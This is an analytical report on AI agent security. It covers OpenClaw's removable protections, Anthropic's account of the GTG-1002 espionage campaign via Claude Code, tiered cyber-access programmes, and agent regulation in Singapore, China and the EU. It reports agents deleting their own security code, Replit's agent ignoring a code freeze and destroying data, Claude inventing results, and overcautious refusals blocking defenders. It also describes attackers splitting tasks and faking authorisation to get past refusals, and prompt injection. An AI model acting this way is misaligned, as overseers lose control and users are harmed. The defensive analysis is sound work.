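AIIA also wants users to prepare for an agent that gets out of control by naming a security administrator who knows how to stop it, disable its credentials and disconnect its machine. This is sensible for a bank or a factory but unrealistic for most people at home.

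A more basic problem is that someone who downloads OpenClaw from GitHub may have no provider in AIIA's sense. In that case, nobody has agreed to explain the risks, switch off dangerous tools or clean up afterwards. The user must also do the provider's half of the checklist, or it won't get done. Hosted services avoid this problem, and several of the companies that helped write the guide are cloud providers.

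### Protection that the owner can remove

ClawHub's reporting option improved the marketplace but did not make the agent safer. The April 2026 version of OpenClaw that Pirch and colleagues tested still ran without a sandbox unless the user set one up.

A protection trained into a model works only while the owner keeps using that model, and OpenClaw lets the owner switch to a cheaper or more obedient one. A company that hosts a model can still impose limits that owners cannot remove. One agent in *Agents of Chaos* used Kimi K2.5 through the servers of the model's maker, and the agent's replies on politically sensitive subjects broke off with an "unknown error". The owner could not turn this off or see the reason. This kind of control could also stop attacks, but the provider decides what to use it for.

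Protections in OpenClaw's own software are easier to remove because the code is open and the agent can edit it. Both the owner and an attacker can exploit this. In one test by Pirch and colleagues, an approved contact asked OpenClaw to delete security measures from its code, and it did so with every model except GPT-5.5. NemoClaw blocked this attack because it runs the agent in a container where the agent cannot change its program files or configuration.

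Built-in protection can therefore withstand an attacker if the agent has no power to change it, but an owner who controls the machine can still remove it, which Zhao Jingwu calls breaking an agent's armour. Owners are more likely to do this if the protection gets in their way. Many Claude Code users have turned off its permission checks, probably because the prompts kept interrupting their work. NemoClaw also keeps credentials where the agent can't read them, and an owner who never notices this has little reason to undo it.

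## A spying campaign run with Claude Code

In September 2025, Anthropic found that a group was using Claude Code to break into other organisations' computers. The agent was following the orders of its user, the attacker, and had not been hijacked. China's Opinions list automated attacks of this kind among the application-derived risks.

### Anthropic's account of GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions but did not name the victims.

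The operators built software that divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several instances of Claude. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source programs for security testing. Claude searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen credentials and sorted the data it obtained.

Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, which were moving from searching to attacking, using stolen credentials to reach more systems, and deciding what data to take. Claude Code's ordinary users also seem to pay most attention to large decisions.

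Claude made mistakes that slowed the operators down. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The campaign used a 2025 model, and more recent models need less help.

To get Claude to cooperate, the operators said they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were doing defensive testing. They also gave Claude each job without the rest of the plan, so each one looked like routine technical work.

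The sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing systems to detect attacks earlier. But the bans could not undo the intrusions, and Anthropic found signs that the group had already given other teams its access to the breached systems.

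### Doubts about the evidence

Many security researchers were sceptical. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reported that some called Anthropic's account "made up" and others thought the company had overstated the incident. According to the article, the security expert Kevin Beaumont pointed out that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as an attacker's server addresses, that other organisations can search for in their own records. Without them, outsiders can't easily confirm the attacks or the link to China.

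Other critics focused on how much the agent did alone (Ars Technica, *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous*, 2025; Live Science, *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*). Some thought Anthropic had played down the human role, and some suspected the claims were marketing, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*.

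Anthropic's main evidence of autonomy is the operation's speed. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, sometimes several per second, which is too fast for people typing instructions. A simple script can also send requests that fast, so the speed shows that the attack was automated, but not how much of the judgement came from Claude and how much from the software the operators had written around it.

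The 80 to 90% figure also depends on what Anthropic counted. In the example above, people worked for ten minutes and Claude for four hours, so people accounted for about 4% of the total time, well below the 10 to 20% of effort that Anthropic attributes to them overall. People presumably spent much longer building the attack software, and it's unclear whether the estimate includes that work.

Anthropic seems not to have publicly supplied the missing traces. In its original report, it conceded that Claude invented results and that only a few intrusions succeeded, which would be odd in pure marketing. The misuse itself is quite believable, since Anthropic could see the requests on its own service, but the exact share of the work Claude did autonomously is much less certain.

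Anthropic reported more misuse after GTG-1002. Its September 2026 report covers 37 labelled groups, according to the listing in Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software. The listing does not show how many of them used agents or whether their attacks worked.

### Where trained refusal stops helping

Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and this works well when the harm is obvious. In tests for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of clearly harmful requests with no system message, and to 99.53% with the system message from Anthropic's consumer app.

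A scan of a company's server may be part of a lawful test that the company has paid for or the first step of an attack, and the commands can be identical. An email asking a customer to use a new bank account may likewise come from a real supplier or a fraudster.

Suppose 1,000 people ask a model to check whether a server has a known flaw, and ten of them are attackers. If all the requests look the same, the model has to either help the ten attackers or refuse 990 honest people. A more intelligent model can't tell them apart either, because the difference isn't in the text. An attacker who is asked for proof of permission can invent a contract, and the model can't phone the company named in it.

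The model can do better when the task itself involves deception. In Anthropic's tests of influence campaigns, Mythos 5.1 helped write a social media campaign's messages but refused to produce the posting schedule and account histories that would have made the accounts look like independent people.

Claude may have missed evidence of this kind in the GTG-1002 campaign. Claude sorted stolen data by intelligence value, which a lawful tester would rarely need to do. So better training might have stopped some later steps, even if the early scans looked innocent.

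Newer models are not clearly better at this. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. It also sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, or relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation.

Splitting an attack into smaller requests can also still work to some extent. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic had hired, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on known vulnerabilities. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the goal. In ten sessions, the testers split the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Four of those sessions produced a working attack, but only with help from a weaker second model, which Anthropic thinks could have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1.

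### What a provider can see across accounts

A company that hosts a model can compare many sessions. One instance of Claude might receive a request to scan one server, while Anthropic can see related accounts scanning dozens of organisations at once, day after day, at a speed no person could sustain. Anthropic can also link a new account to one it has already banned.

This pattern is still only a reason to investigate, because a large testing firm may also work for many clients at once. But the provider, unlike the model, can demand proof of identity, contact the targets, or suspend an account while it checks.

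The provider can also pass some of what it knows about a user to the model. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can apply stricter limits to requests with both good and bad uses when the user has been flagged as potentially high-risk. Two people could then get different answers to the same words, which isn't possible when the model decides whether to refuse from the text alone.

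Monitoring has three main weaknesses:

- **It can be late.** GTG-1002 had already broken into several organisations when Anthropic detected it.
- **It covers one company's service.** In the Trajectory Labs sessions that used a second model, Anthropic would have seen only the innocent-looking half of the work if that model had belonged to someone else.
- **It needs access to customers' data.** Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the company keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. A security team may not want another company to hold details of its unpatched flaws.

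### One model with different safeguards

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began varying what a model will do based on who is using it. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, have identical weights. Fable is for general use, while only vetted users can use Mythos, which has looser safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 kept the same arrangement.

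Anthropic checks Fable's traffic for cybersecurity risks in two stages. A small program called a probe reads the model's internal activity and flags conversations that seem related to hacking. A separate language model then helps decide whether to block them. On most products, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests. Fable 5.1 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, although its underlying model is much better at them.

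Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code (the code programmers write) but not in compiled programs (the version computers run). Defenders usually have their own source code, while attackers often have only the compiled program. Fable 5.1 also blocks penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and the writing of exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), according to tbreak.

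These checks are a designed protection, since they are outside the model and Anthropic can change them for one customer without retraining the model. They work only when Anthropic runs the model on servers it controls.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after Fable 5.1. It was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. At launch, the public version could do defensive work such as reviewing code but was blocked from creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get the model's most advanced cyber functions.

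OpenAI's access programme for defenders, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the checks around a general model, and Daybreak Red provides models trained specially for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often models completed requests for advanced work such as developing exploits:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
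|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the usual checks | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outside checks made almost no difference to these requests, because the model itself still refused. OpenAI had to train another version to change that. Refusals trained into a model therefore keep working if the outside checks fail, but the provider can't easily switch them off for someone it trusts.

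In November, OpenAI gave selected Daybreak Red customers GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised security research. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI monitors whether the model's behaviour matches what each user is authorised to do. By default, API requests must also come from approved networks.

### Who gets access

Early access was very narrow. In April 2026, only about 40 organisations were getting Mythos Preview, while OpenAI was offering more capabilities to users who passed stricter identity checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic has since moved towards OpenAI's approach. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now has three tiers:

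| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who may apply | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Proof of identity or business registration, secure login |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Evidence of security work, background checks, company-controlled devices |
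| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | In-depth review together with the US government |

To get Red Team Access without an industry accreditation, a small testing firm must show at least a year of business registration, two certified testers, public information about its services and recent proof of client work. Every tier still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Anthropic can withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies.

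OpenAI has similar checks for Daybreak, including identity verification, monitoring and a legal statement about the intended use. Individual members have had to use hardware security keys since September.

These checks would have made GTG-1002's cover story harder to maintain, because the operators would have needed a registered firm with a record of security work, not just a claim in a prompt. A well-funded state group might still set up such a firm or take over an approved account. Accounts with access to more powerful tools are more valuable to steal, which is probably why both companies ask for stronger logins.

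Verifying someone's identity also doesn't show what they will do next. The insider who had the firewall logs deleted would have passed an identity check, so approved users still need monitoring.

### What the restrictions cost defenders

Many defenders have run into high refusal rates from leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards can block legitimate defensive work. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1 will keep blocking some harmless requests while it improves its classifiers. Fable 5.1 does improve on Fable 5, with about 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session, according to an Anthropic figure reported by tbreak.

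Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Independent researchers can get only Defense Access, so they can't use the program to write exploits, even if that is their normal work. A firm needs separate approval to use its access for clients.

Approved users can lose access for reasons unrelated to them. US export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time in 2026, and Anthropic restored it to some US organisations after the government agreed.

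Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raises the wider concern that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to broaden access. Anthropic offers Mythos to business customers through Claude Security, a product that scans code and suggests repairs for people to review. Customers get much of the defensive benefit without being able to direct the model freely. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme that subsidises access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources.

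### When the weights are open

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy on their own machines. The developer can't see what users ask the model, ban them or take the copy back. Users can run it without any outside checks and train it further until it stops refusing. A new licence or a safer version doesn't change the copies people already have.

A hosting company can still restrict its customers, as one OpenClaw owner found with Kimi K2.5. A group like GTG-1002 could avoid such restrictions by using its own hardware, but running many agents at once there would cost more and take more skill than opening an account.

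Some security researchers argue that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them behind attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). The strength of this complaint depends on the task. After someone reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7, a successor to the open-weight model that ran the agent Ash, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Blocking such work on Fable therefore inconveniences defenders while barely slowing attackers.

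Restrictions make more sense for work that only the strongest models can do, but the benefit is temporary. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes limited access as a way to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models become widely available. This time is useful only if defenders install the fixes.

After that, organisations have to rely on their own security. Beaumont's criticism of the GTG-1002 report is somewhat reassuring. He thought existing detection methods would probably work against the campaign because the agent used familiar open-source tools. A company that can spot an intruder using those tools does not need to know whether a person or a model is running them, or whose model it is.

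## Rules that divide duties between developers and deployers

Suppose a bank buys a customer service agent from a software vendor, which built it on another company's model. The bank connects the agent to customers' accounts, where it can look up transactions, block a lost card and make transfers. When a customer asks about recent transactions, the agent reads the reference lines of payments, so anyone who pays the customer can write text that the agent will read.

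Official texts differ on how much security work belongs to the bank. Singapore and China have written voluntary guidance mainly for organisations that deploy agents, so most of the work falls to the bank. The EU's AI Act is binding and puts more of the work on the vendor, but its strictest duties cover only certain uses and won't apply until December 2027.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore launched a governance framework on 22 January 2026 for organisations that deploy AI agents, whether they build the agents or buy them, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

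The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, wrote the framework and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) has four dimensions:

- Assess the risks first, and limit them by choosing suitable tasks and restricting the agent.
- Make people accountable, and decide which actions need their approval.
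- Use technical controls, test the agent before deployment and monitor it afterwards.
- Tell users what the agent can do and what they are responsible for, and train employees who work with it.

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, the actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, how freely it decides what to do next. An agent that can make transfers has a large action-space but little autonomy if it must follow a fixed procedure and get approval for each transfer.

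IMDA recommends least privilege to limit an agent's action-space. A deployer can limit the agent's autonomy by writing a procedure for it to follow. IMDA prefers limits that software enforces to instructions in a prompt. If the agent should never close accounts, the bank should withhold the tool for doing so rather than tell the agent not to use it. Lemkin's code freeze, which Replit's agent ignored, was only an instruction in a prompt.

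Each agent should also have its own identity, tied to a responsible person or department and recorded in a central list. As a rule of thumb, people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. An agent working for one customer should therefore have access only to that customer's accounts. An instruction hidden in a payment reference might still make the agent move that customer's money, but it could not make the agent reveal anyone else's balance. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems do not work well when one agent acts for many people with different permissions, as the bank's agent does.

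IMDA includes examples from companies that have set such limits:

- **OCBC**, a Singapore bank, has agents at its private banking subsidiary that read customers' financial documents and draft a memo on where their wealth came from. The agents start only when a predefined workflow triggers them. People check the work partway through and approve the final memo, and the agents make no credit decisions.
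- **Dayos**, an automation company, lets its agent resolve about 60% of internal IT requests alone, such as password resets. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include changes to permissions and production systems.
- **Terminal 3**, a data company, uses an agent to pay salaries. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets which records the agent may use and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits and keeps salaries and account numbers away from the agent.

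Terminal 3's design is the most relevant to the bank because its limits, like CaMeL's, should hold even if someone manipulates the model. The agent could still make a wrong payment below the maximum. All three accounts describe the companies' own systems, and IMDA gives no independent test results for them.

### What IMDA asks before and after deployment

Before deployment, IMDA wants organisations to judge how severe a failure would be and how likely it is. Access to sensitive data and irreversible actions increase the severity. Greater autonomy, complex tasks and exposure to outside systems increase the likelihood. Buying an agent whose workings the buyer cannot see can also increase it. Most of these factors raise the risk of the bank's agent. IMDA notes that ordinary software with fixed steps suits some tasks better.

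The organisation should then test whether the agent completes its tasks, follows policy, asks for approval when required and uses the right tools with the right inputs. Because agents behave differently from one run to the next, IMDA recommends repeating the tests in conditions close to real use.

In one example from the framework, the consultancy Knovel tested an internal agent at the property company City Developments Limited using seven accounts with different access rights. The testers asked indirect questions about subjects each account had no right to see, such as a hotel's revenue, and compared the answers with those given to authorised accounts. A bank could use the same test to check whether one customer can get information about another.

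IMDA recommends a gradual rollout. For example, Singapore's government technology agency first gave coding agents only to its own employees, on lower-risk systems and without Model Context Protocol connectors. It set up central logging and a list of approved connectors before extending access to other agencies and, later, contractors.

Once the agent is in use, the organisation should log its actions and set alerts for events such as attempts at unauthorised access. Serious alerts might stop the agent until a person has reviewed them. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should refuse it.

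IMDA wants human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, including payments. It also suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change the agent's actions and how quickly they respond. As with Claude Code's permission prompts, a low rejection rate alone doesn't prove that reviewers have stopped paying attention.

IMDA recommends that contracts for bought agents set terms for security, performance and data protection. The buyer should also ask for features such as narrowly limited access keys and logs of tool calls. If the vendor can't provide them, the buyer should consider another solution or give the agent less access.

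### China's guidelines for deployment and use

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued its guidelines on 1 July 2026 after a consultation from 31 March to 15 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines*. MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* describes a draft that covered only open-source agents of the OpenClaw type. This was probably the consultation draft, and if so, TC260 broadened it considerably before issuing the guidelines.

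USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*, a notice from a technology industry association, describes the guidelines as support for both individuals and organisations. MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026) lists five stages and the main requirements. The last column applies them to the bank:

| Stage | Main requirement | What the bank might do |
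|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Assess the agent's security before use | Decide whether it should reach customer accounts at all |
| Preparation | Harden the system before deployment | Remove unneeded tools and change weak default settings |
| Deployment | Apply strict permission controls | Limit each session to one customer's accounts |
| Use | Keep those controls in place | Review permissions whenever the agent gets a new task |
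| Suspension | Securely erase all data when retiring the agent | Clear its memory and stored customer data |

Erasing all data, taken literally, would also destroy the logs that investigators might need. A bank that also followed AIIA's advice to keep important logs would have to store them separately from the agent's own data.

The guidelines are voluntary. In an earlier draft from January, TC260 describes its practice guides as technical documents that offer guidance on applying standards. However, the guidelines refer to China's binding laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, so a bank that ignores the guidelines may break one of those laws.

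TC260 is also drafting guidance for companies that supply agents. On 29 July it published drafts on how agents interact and on AI browsers, addressed to providers of browsers, agent services and tools, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Two Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guidelines* (2026). The consultation closed on 12 August, and there seems to be no final version of the interaction guide yet.

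Xinhua reported in July that China had approved work on a mandatory national standard for the security of agents offered to the public. China's 2026 policy on agents had already supported mandatory standards in several sectors. One of the new standard's three lead drafters is China Mobile, whose employees wrote the benchmark submitted to the IETF. The standard is supposed to turn broad policy limits into requirements that testers can check, and to give regulators a legal basis for deciding which products may enter the market. It would probably cover the bank's agent, because the bank's customers use it.

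### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes. In the example, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The model's developer has separate duties, including giving technical information to businesses that build on the model.

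The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which it defines mainly by their purpose. Its list of high-risk purposes includes assessing whether a person is creditworthy, but not answering questions about an account or making transfers. The bank's agent is therefore probably not high-risk, even though it could empty a customer's account. The vendor would still have to design it so that customers know they are dealing with an AI system.

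If the vendor sold the agent for credit assessment, it would have to:

- manage risks throughout the system's life, including those from foreseeable misuse
- build in logging and ways for people to oversee the system
- make it suitably accurate and resistant to attack
- write technical documentation and instructions for the deployer
- check that the system complies with the Act before selling it, which for credit assessment the vendor can do itself.

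The bank would have to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. If the bank had reason to think the system posed a serious risk, it would have to stop using it and inform the vendor and the authorities. Before first using the system for credit assessment, the bank would have to assess its effects on people's fundamental rights.

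A deployer takes on a provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

The bank could quite easily do the last of these. If it bought the agent for customer service and later told it to assess loan applications, the bank would become the provider and would need technical documentation for an agent it had not built. The original vendor would normally have to help, but not if it had clearly ruled out turning the agent into a high-risk system. A cautious vendor can therefore add a sentence to its terms and leave the bank with duties it may be unable to meet.

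It is harder to say when a new connection is a substantial modification. A change counts as one if the provider did not foresee it in its original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A connection that the provider had already assessed would not count, but one that gave a credit agent an unforeseen source of personal data might.

These high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that entered into force on 27 July, as the National Law Review (2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and toys.

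### NIST and the joint guidance

Private companies can choose whether to follow NIST's publications, and NIST has not yet settled how developers and deployers should divide the work of securing agents. Its January 2026 notice only asked for information. In February 2026, NIST launched an initiative to support industry-led standards for agents and asked for comments on how to identify agents and control their access.

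NIST proposed a clearer division in an August 2025 concept paper, with separate sets of security controls for organisations that use a single agent, organisations that use several agents together, and AI developers. A vendor and a bank would therefore follow different controls.

The joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, which is also voluntary, already partly divides duties between developers and deployers. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the section on development addresses AI developers and vendors. That section covers testing, red teaming (simulated attacks), resilience and accountability, while another covers controls at deployment.

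### Who does what at the bank

| Task | Singapore's framework (voluntary) | TC260's guidelines (voluntary) | EU AI Act, if the agent is high-risk (binding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the agent | The bank, even if the vendor has tested it | The bank, before use | The vendor, before sale |
| Set its permissions | The bank | The bank | The vendor provides controls and instructions, and the bank follows them |
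| Watch it | The bank | The bank | The bank monitors its own use, and the vendor monitors the product |
| Stop it | The bank | The bank, which also erases its data | The bank suspends use, and the vendor corrects, disables or recalls the product |

The vendor and the bank both need to test the agent. The vendor can attack it thousands of times and ask the model's developer to fix weaknesses, but it can't check whether the bank has mixed up two customers' records. The bank can test its own connections, and those tests should include payment references that contain hidden instructions.

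The bank should set the permissions, since it knows what each customer may do. Mondaq's legal commentary puts automatic payments and credit decisions in the highest of its four risk levels. For payments, it recommends a second authorisation or having a person carry out the action. A bank could let the agent block a card immediately, because that is easy to reverse, but require the customer to approve each transfer in the banking app, outside the agent's control.

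Monitoring also has to involve both companies. The bank can see that the agent has started making unusual transfers, while the vendor may see the same attack at several banks. The bank should be able to stop the agent by revoking its credentials, without waiting for the vendor.

### What the rules leave uncovered

Deployers, such as a bank using a vendor's agent, can't inspect how a developer trained a model, and their own tests can't make up for that. The vendor may know little more, because it bought the model from someone else. The EU AI Act's documentation duties help somewhat, though the model developer must give its technical information to the vendor rather than the bank.

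Public information does not fill this gap. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents using public sources and correspondence with developers. It found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy.

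The index covers the situation at the end of 2025, and developers may have run tests without publishing them. A large bank can demand test results under a confidentiality agreement, but a small business may have to rely largely on the vendor's claims when choosing an agent.

Developers can't foresee everything that customers will connect to their agents. The drug company MSD therefore lets agents in purchased software act only within that software by default. IMDA explains that vendors will have tested their agents within their own products, but perhaps not on actions that cross into other systems. The default is sensible, but it rules out much of the work that companies want agents to do, such as taking a request from one system and completing it in another.

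The agent can also change after the bank has approved it. IMDA lists model updates among the events that should trigger a new review, and Mondaq advises companies to check how a supplier handles updates before buying. A vendor that runs the agent on its own servers can replace the model overnight. Unless the contract requires advance notice, the bank may not know that it needs to repeat its tests.

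## Whether security belongs in the model, the system or the deployment

Across the seven cases, harm came from attackers, from users and from agents' own mistakes, and no single kind of protection dealt with all of it:

| Case | Source of harm | Built-in protection | What the context added | What reduced the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2026 policy | Attackers, users and the agent's errors | The capabilities in item 8, many still to be researched | The sector and the possible impact | No measured effect yet; the policy plans closer oversight in sensitive sectors |
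| Ranking instructions | Attackers, through text the agent reads | Training | Tools, and software that may label text wrongly | Training against varied attacks, which lowered success rates but not to zero |
| CaMeL | Attackers, through text the agent reads | A plan fixed in advance and an interpreter | The company's policies, and tasks that are hard to plan in advance | The fixed plan together with the policies |
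| Replit | The agent's error | The model's obedience, and rollback | One database for development and live data | Rollback on the day, separate databases afterwards |
| EchoLeak | An attacker's email | A classifier, a link filter and a list of approved sites | Outside mail next to internal files | Microsoft's fix on its own servers |
| OpenClaw | Attackers, people without authority and the agent's errors | The model's refusals, with no sandbox by default | A whole computer, strangers' add-ons and lasting memory | Sandboxes and, in tests, a more resistant model |
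| Spying with Claude Code | The user | Trained refusal | A cover story and tasks split into innocent-looking parts | Monitoring and bans, after some intrusions had succeeded |

Attributing the harm to one source oversimplifies most of these cases. Replit's agent ignored its user, but it could destroy live data only because Replit kept that data in the development database. In *Engineering a Safer World*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2016) applies systems theory to accidents. She considers the choice of a "root cause" arbitrary, because investigators often stop at an event that is familiar, easy to correct or politically acceptable. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, the company and the government blamed the worker who had washed out some pipes. But the plant had also halved its maintenance staff and, to save money, turned off its refrigeration unit.

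People who disagree about where an agent's security belongs are often stopping at different points in the same chain of causes.

### Putting the model first

More people seem to assume that security belongs in the model than argue for it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) reject this view in *AI safety is not a model property*, but describe it as so widespread in the AI community that hardly anyone states it. They think it underlies companies' large investments in attacking their own models before release. A 2026 Anthropic article on trustworthy agents also observes that most policy discussion centres on the model.

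The best argument for putting security in the model is that a model can judge a situation nobody foresaw. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, although they favour system design overall. In one example, an agent asks a billing service for last week's sales, learns that the address it used no longer exists, and proposes a new one. A fixed rule can detect that the two addresses differ, but cannot easily determine whether the new one is the proper replacement or a risky new source of data. They compare this to recognising a cat in a photograph. Programmers can define an edge as a difference between neighbouring pixels, but rules for "cat" are very hard to write, so they train a model instead.

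Some cases support building security into the model. The OpenClaw agent Doug noticed that a researcher had made the same suspicious request to it and another agent, and it warned the other agent, though no rule required it to. All 16 of Pirch and colleagues' attacks on OpenClaw worked with one model, but only five worked with GPT-5.5. When OpenAI removed the outside checks on GPT-5.6 Sol for approved security teams, the model still refused almost all requests for advanced attack work.

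The spying campaign shows the limits of a model's judgement, because the text did not contain the facts that separated an attack from a lawful test. Narayanan and Kapoor give a simpler example. A phishing email may say only that a project is urgent and ask the reader to open a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never sees, so the model could refuse all phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

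Prompt injection also remains a problem for models in general. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a large public competition that produced universal attacks, which succeeded on 21 of 41 target behaviours and across several model families. It concludes that training needs support from system design. Each injection had only one attempt, so an attacker who could retry might have done better. However, the study left out the filters that companies often put around a model, so its results apply more to models than to finished products.

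*AgentSys* (2026) claims that models become more susceptible to injection as they get better at following instructions. This is plausible, since injection works by getting a model to follow a planted instruction. But GPT-5.5's results on OpenClaw don't fit the claim very well, so better training may be able to improve instruction following without making models more susceptible.

Even a perfectly trained model would leave some questions open. If a user asks for a summary of all urgent emails, only the user knows what counts as urgent. Xiang and colleagues also ask what an agent should do after it has correctly ignored a planted instruction. If the purchasing agent finds one in a supplier's attachment, training it to ignore the instruction does not settle whether it should still rely on the delivery date in the same file.

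Those who put the model first can fairly reply that outside limits also have gaps. A useful agent must be allowed to take some actions, and only the model's judgement can keep it from choosing bad ones among them. CaMeL would let an agent send Bob the wrong file if Bob had permission to read it, and a sandbox would let an agent delete records from any database the programmer had approved.

### Putting system design first

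Xiang and colleagues call system-level defences the "skeleton and backbone" of an agent that is both useful and secure. Other work that favours system-level defences, such as the CaMeL paper, emphasises guarantees that hold however often an attacker tries.

According to Leveson's book, a system can be safe even if its parts are unreliable, as long as the failure of a part doesn't put the whole system in a dangerous state. CaMeL applies this principle by treating the model that reads untrusted text as an unreliable part, and Replit's separate databases apply it to the whole agent.

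But a design guarantees only what its designers specified. EchoLeak got past both Microsoft's link filter and its list of approved sites. Xiang and colleagues use CaMeL's policy for bank transfers in a benchmark to show that a fixed rule can be too strict for one task and too lax for another. Roughly, the policy allows a transfer if the recipient's identity comes only from the user and the recipient is allowed to see all the other details.

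- A user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email. The recipient's details are in the email, so the policy blocks a legitimate payment.
- A user asks the agent to pay Joe back for some flowers. The agent looks up the price online, and a planted instruction inflates it. The policy checks where the recipient came from but not the amount, so it allows the payment.

Fixed plans have a similar weakness. An agent debugging a program has to read each error before choosing the next step, and every repair may produce a different error. Xiang and colleagues add that common benchmarks understate this problem, because only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy. Costa and colleagues count data-dependent tasks, a broader category, but even by their count most of AgentDojo suits a fixed plan better than much real work does.

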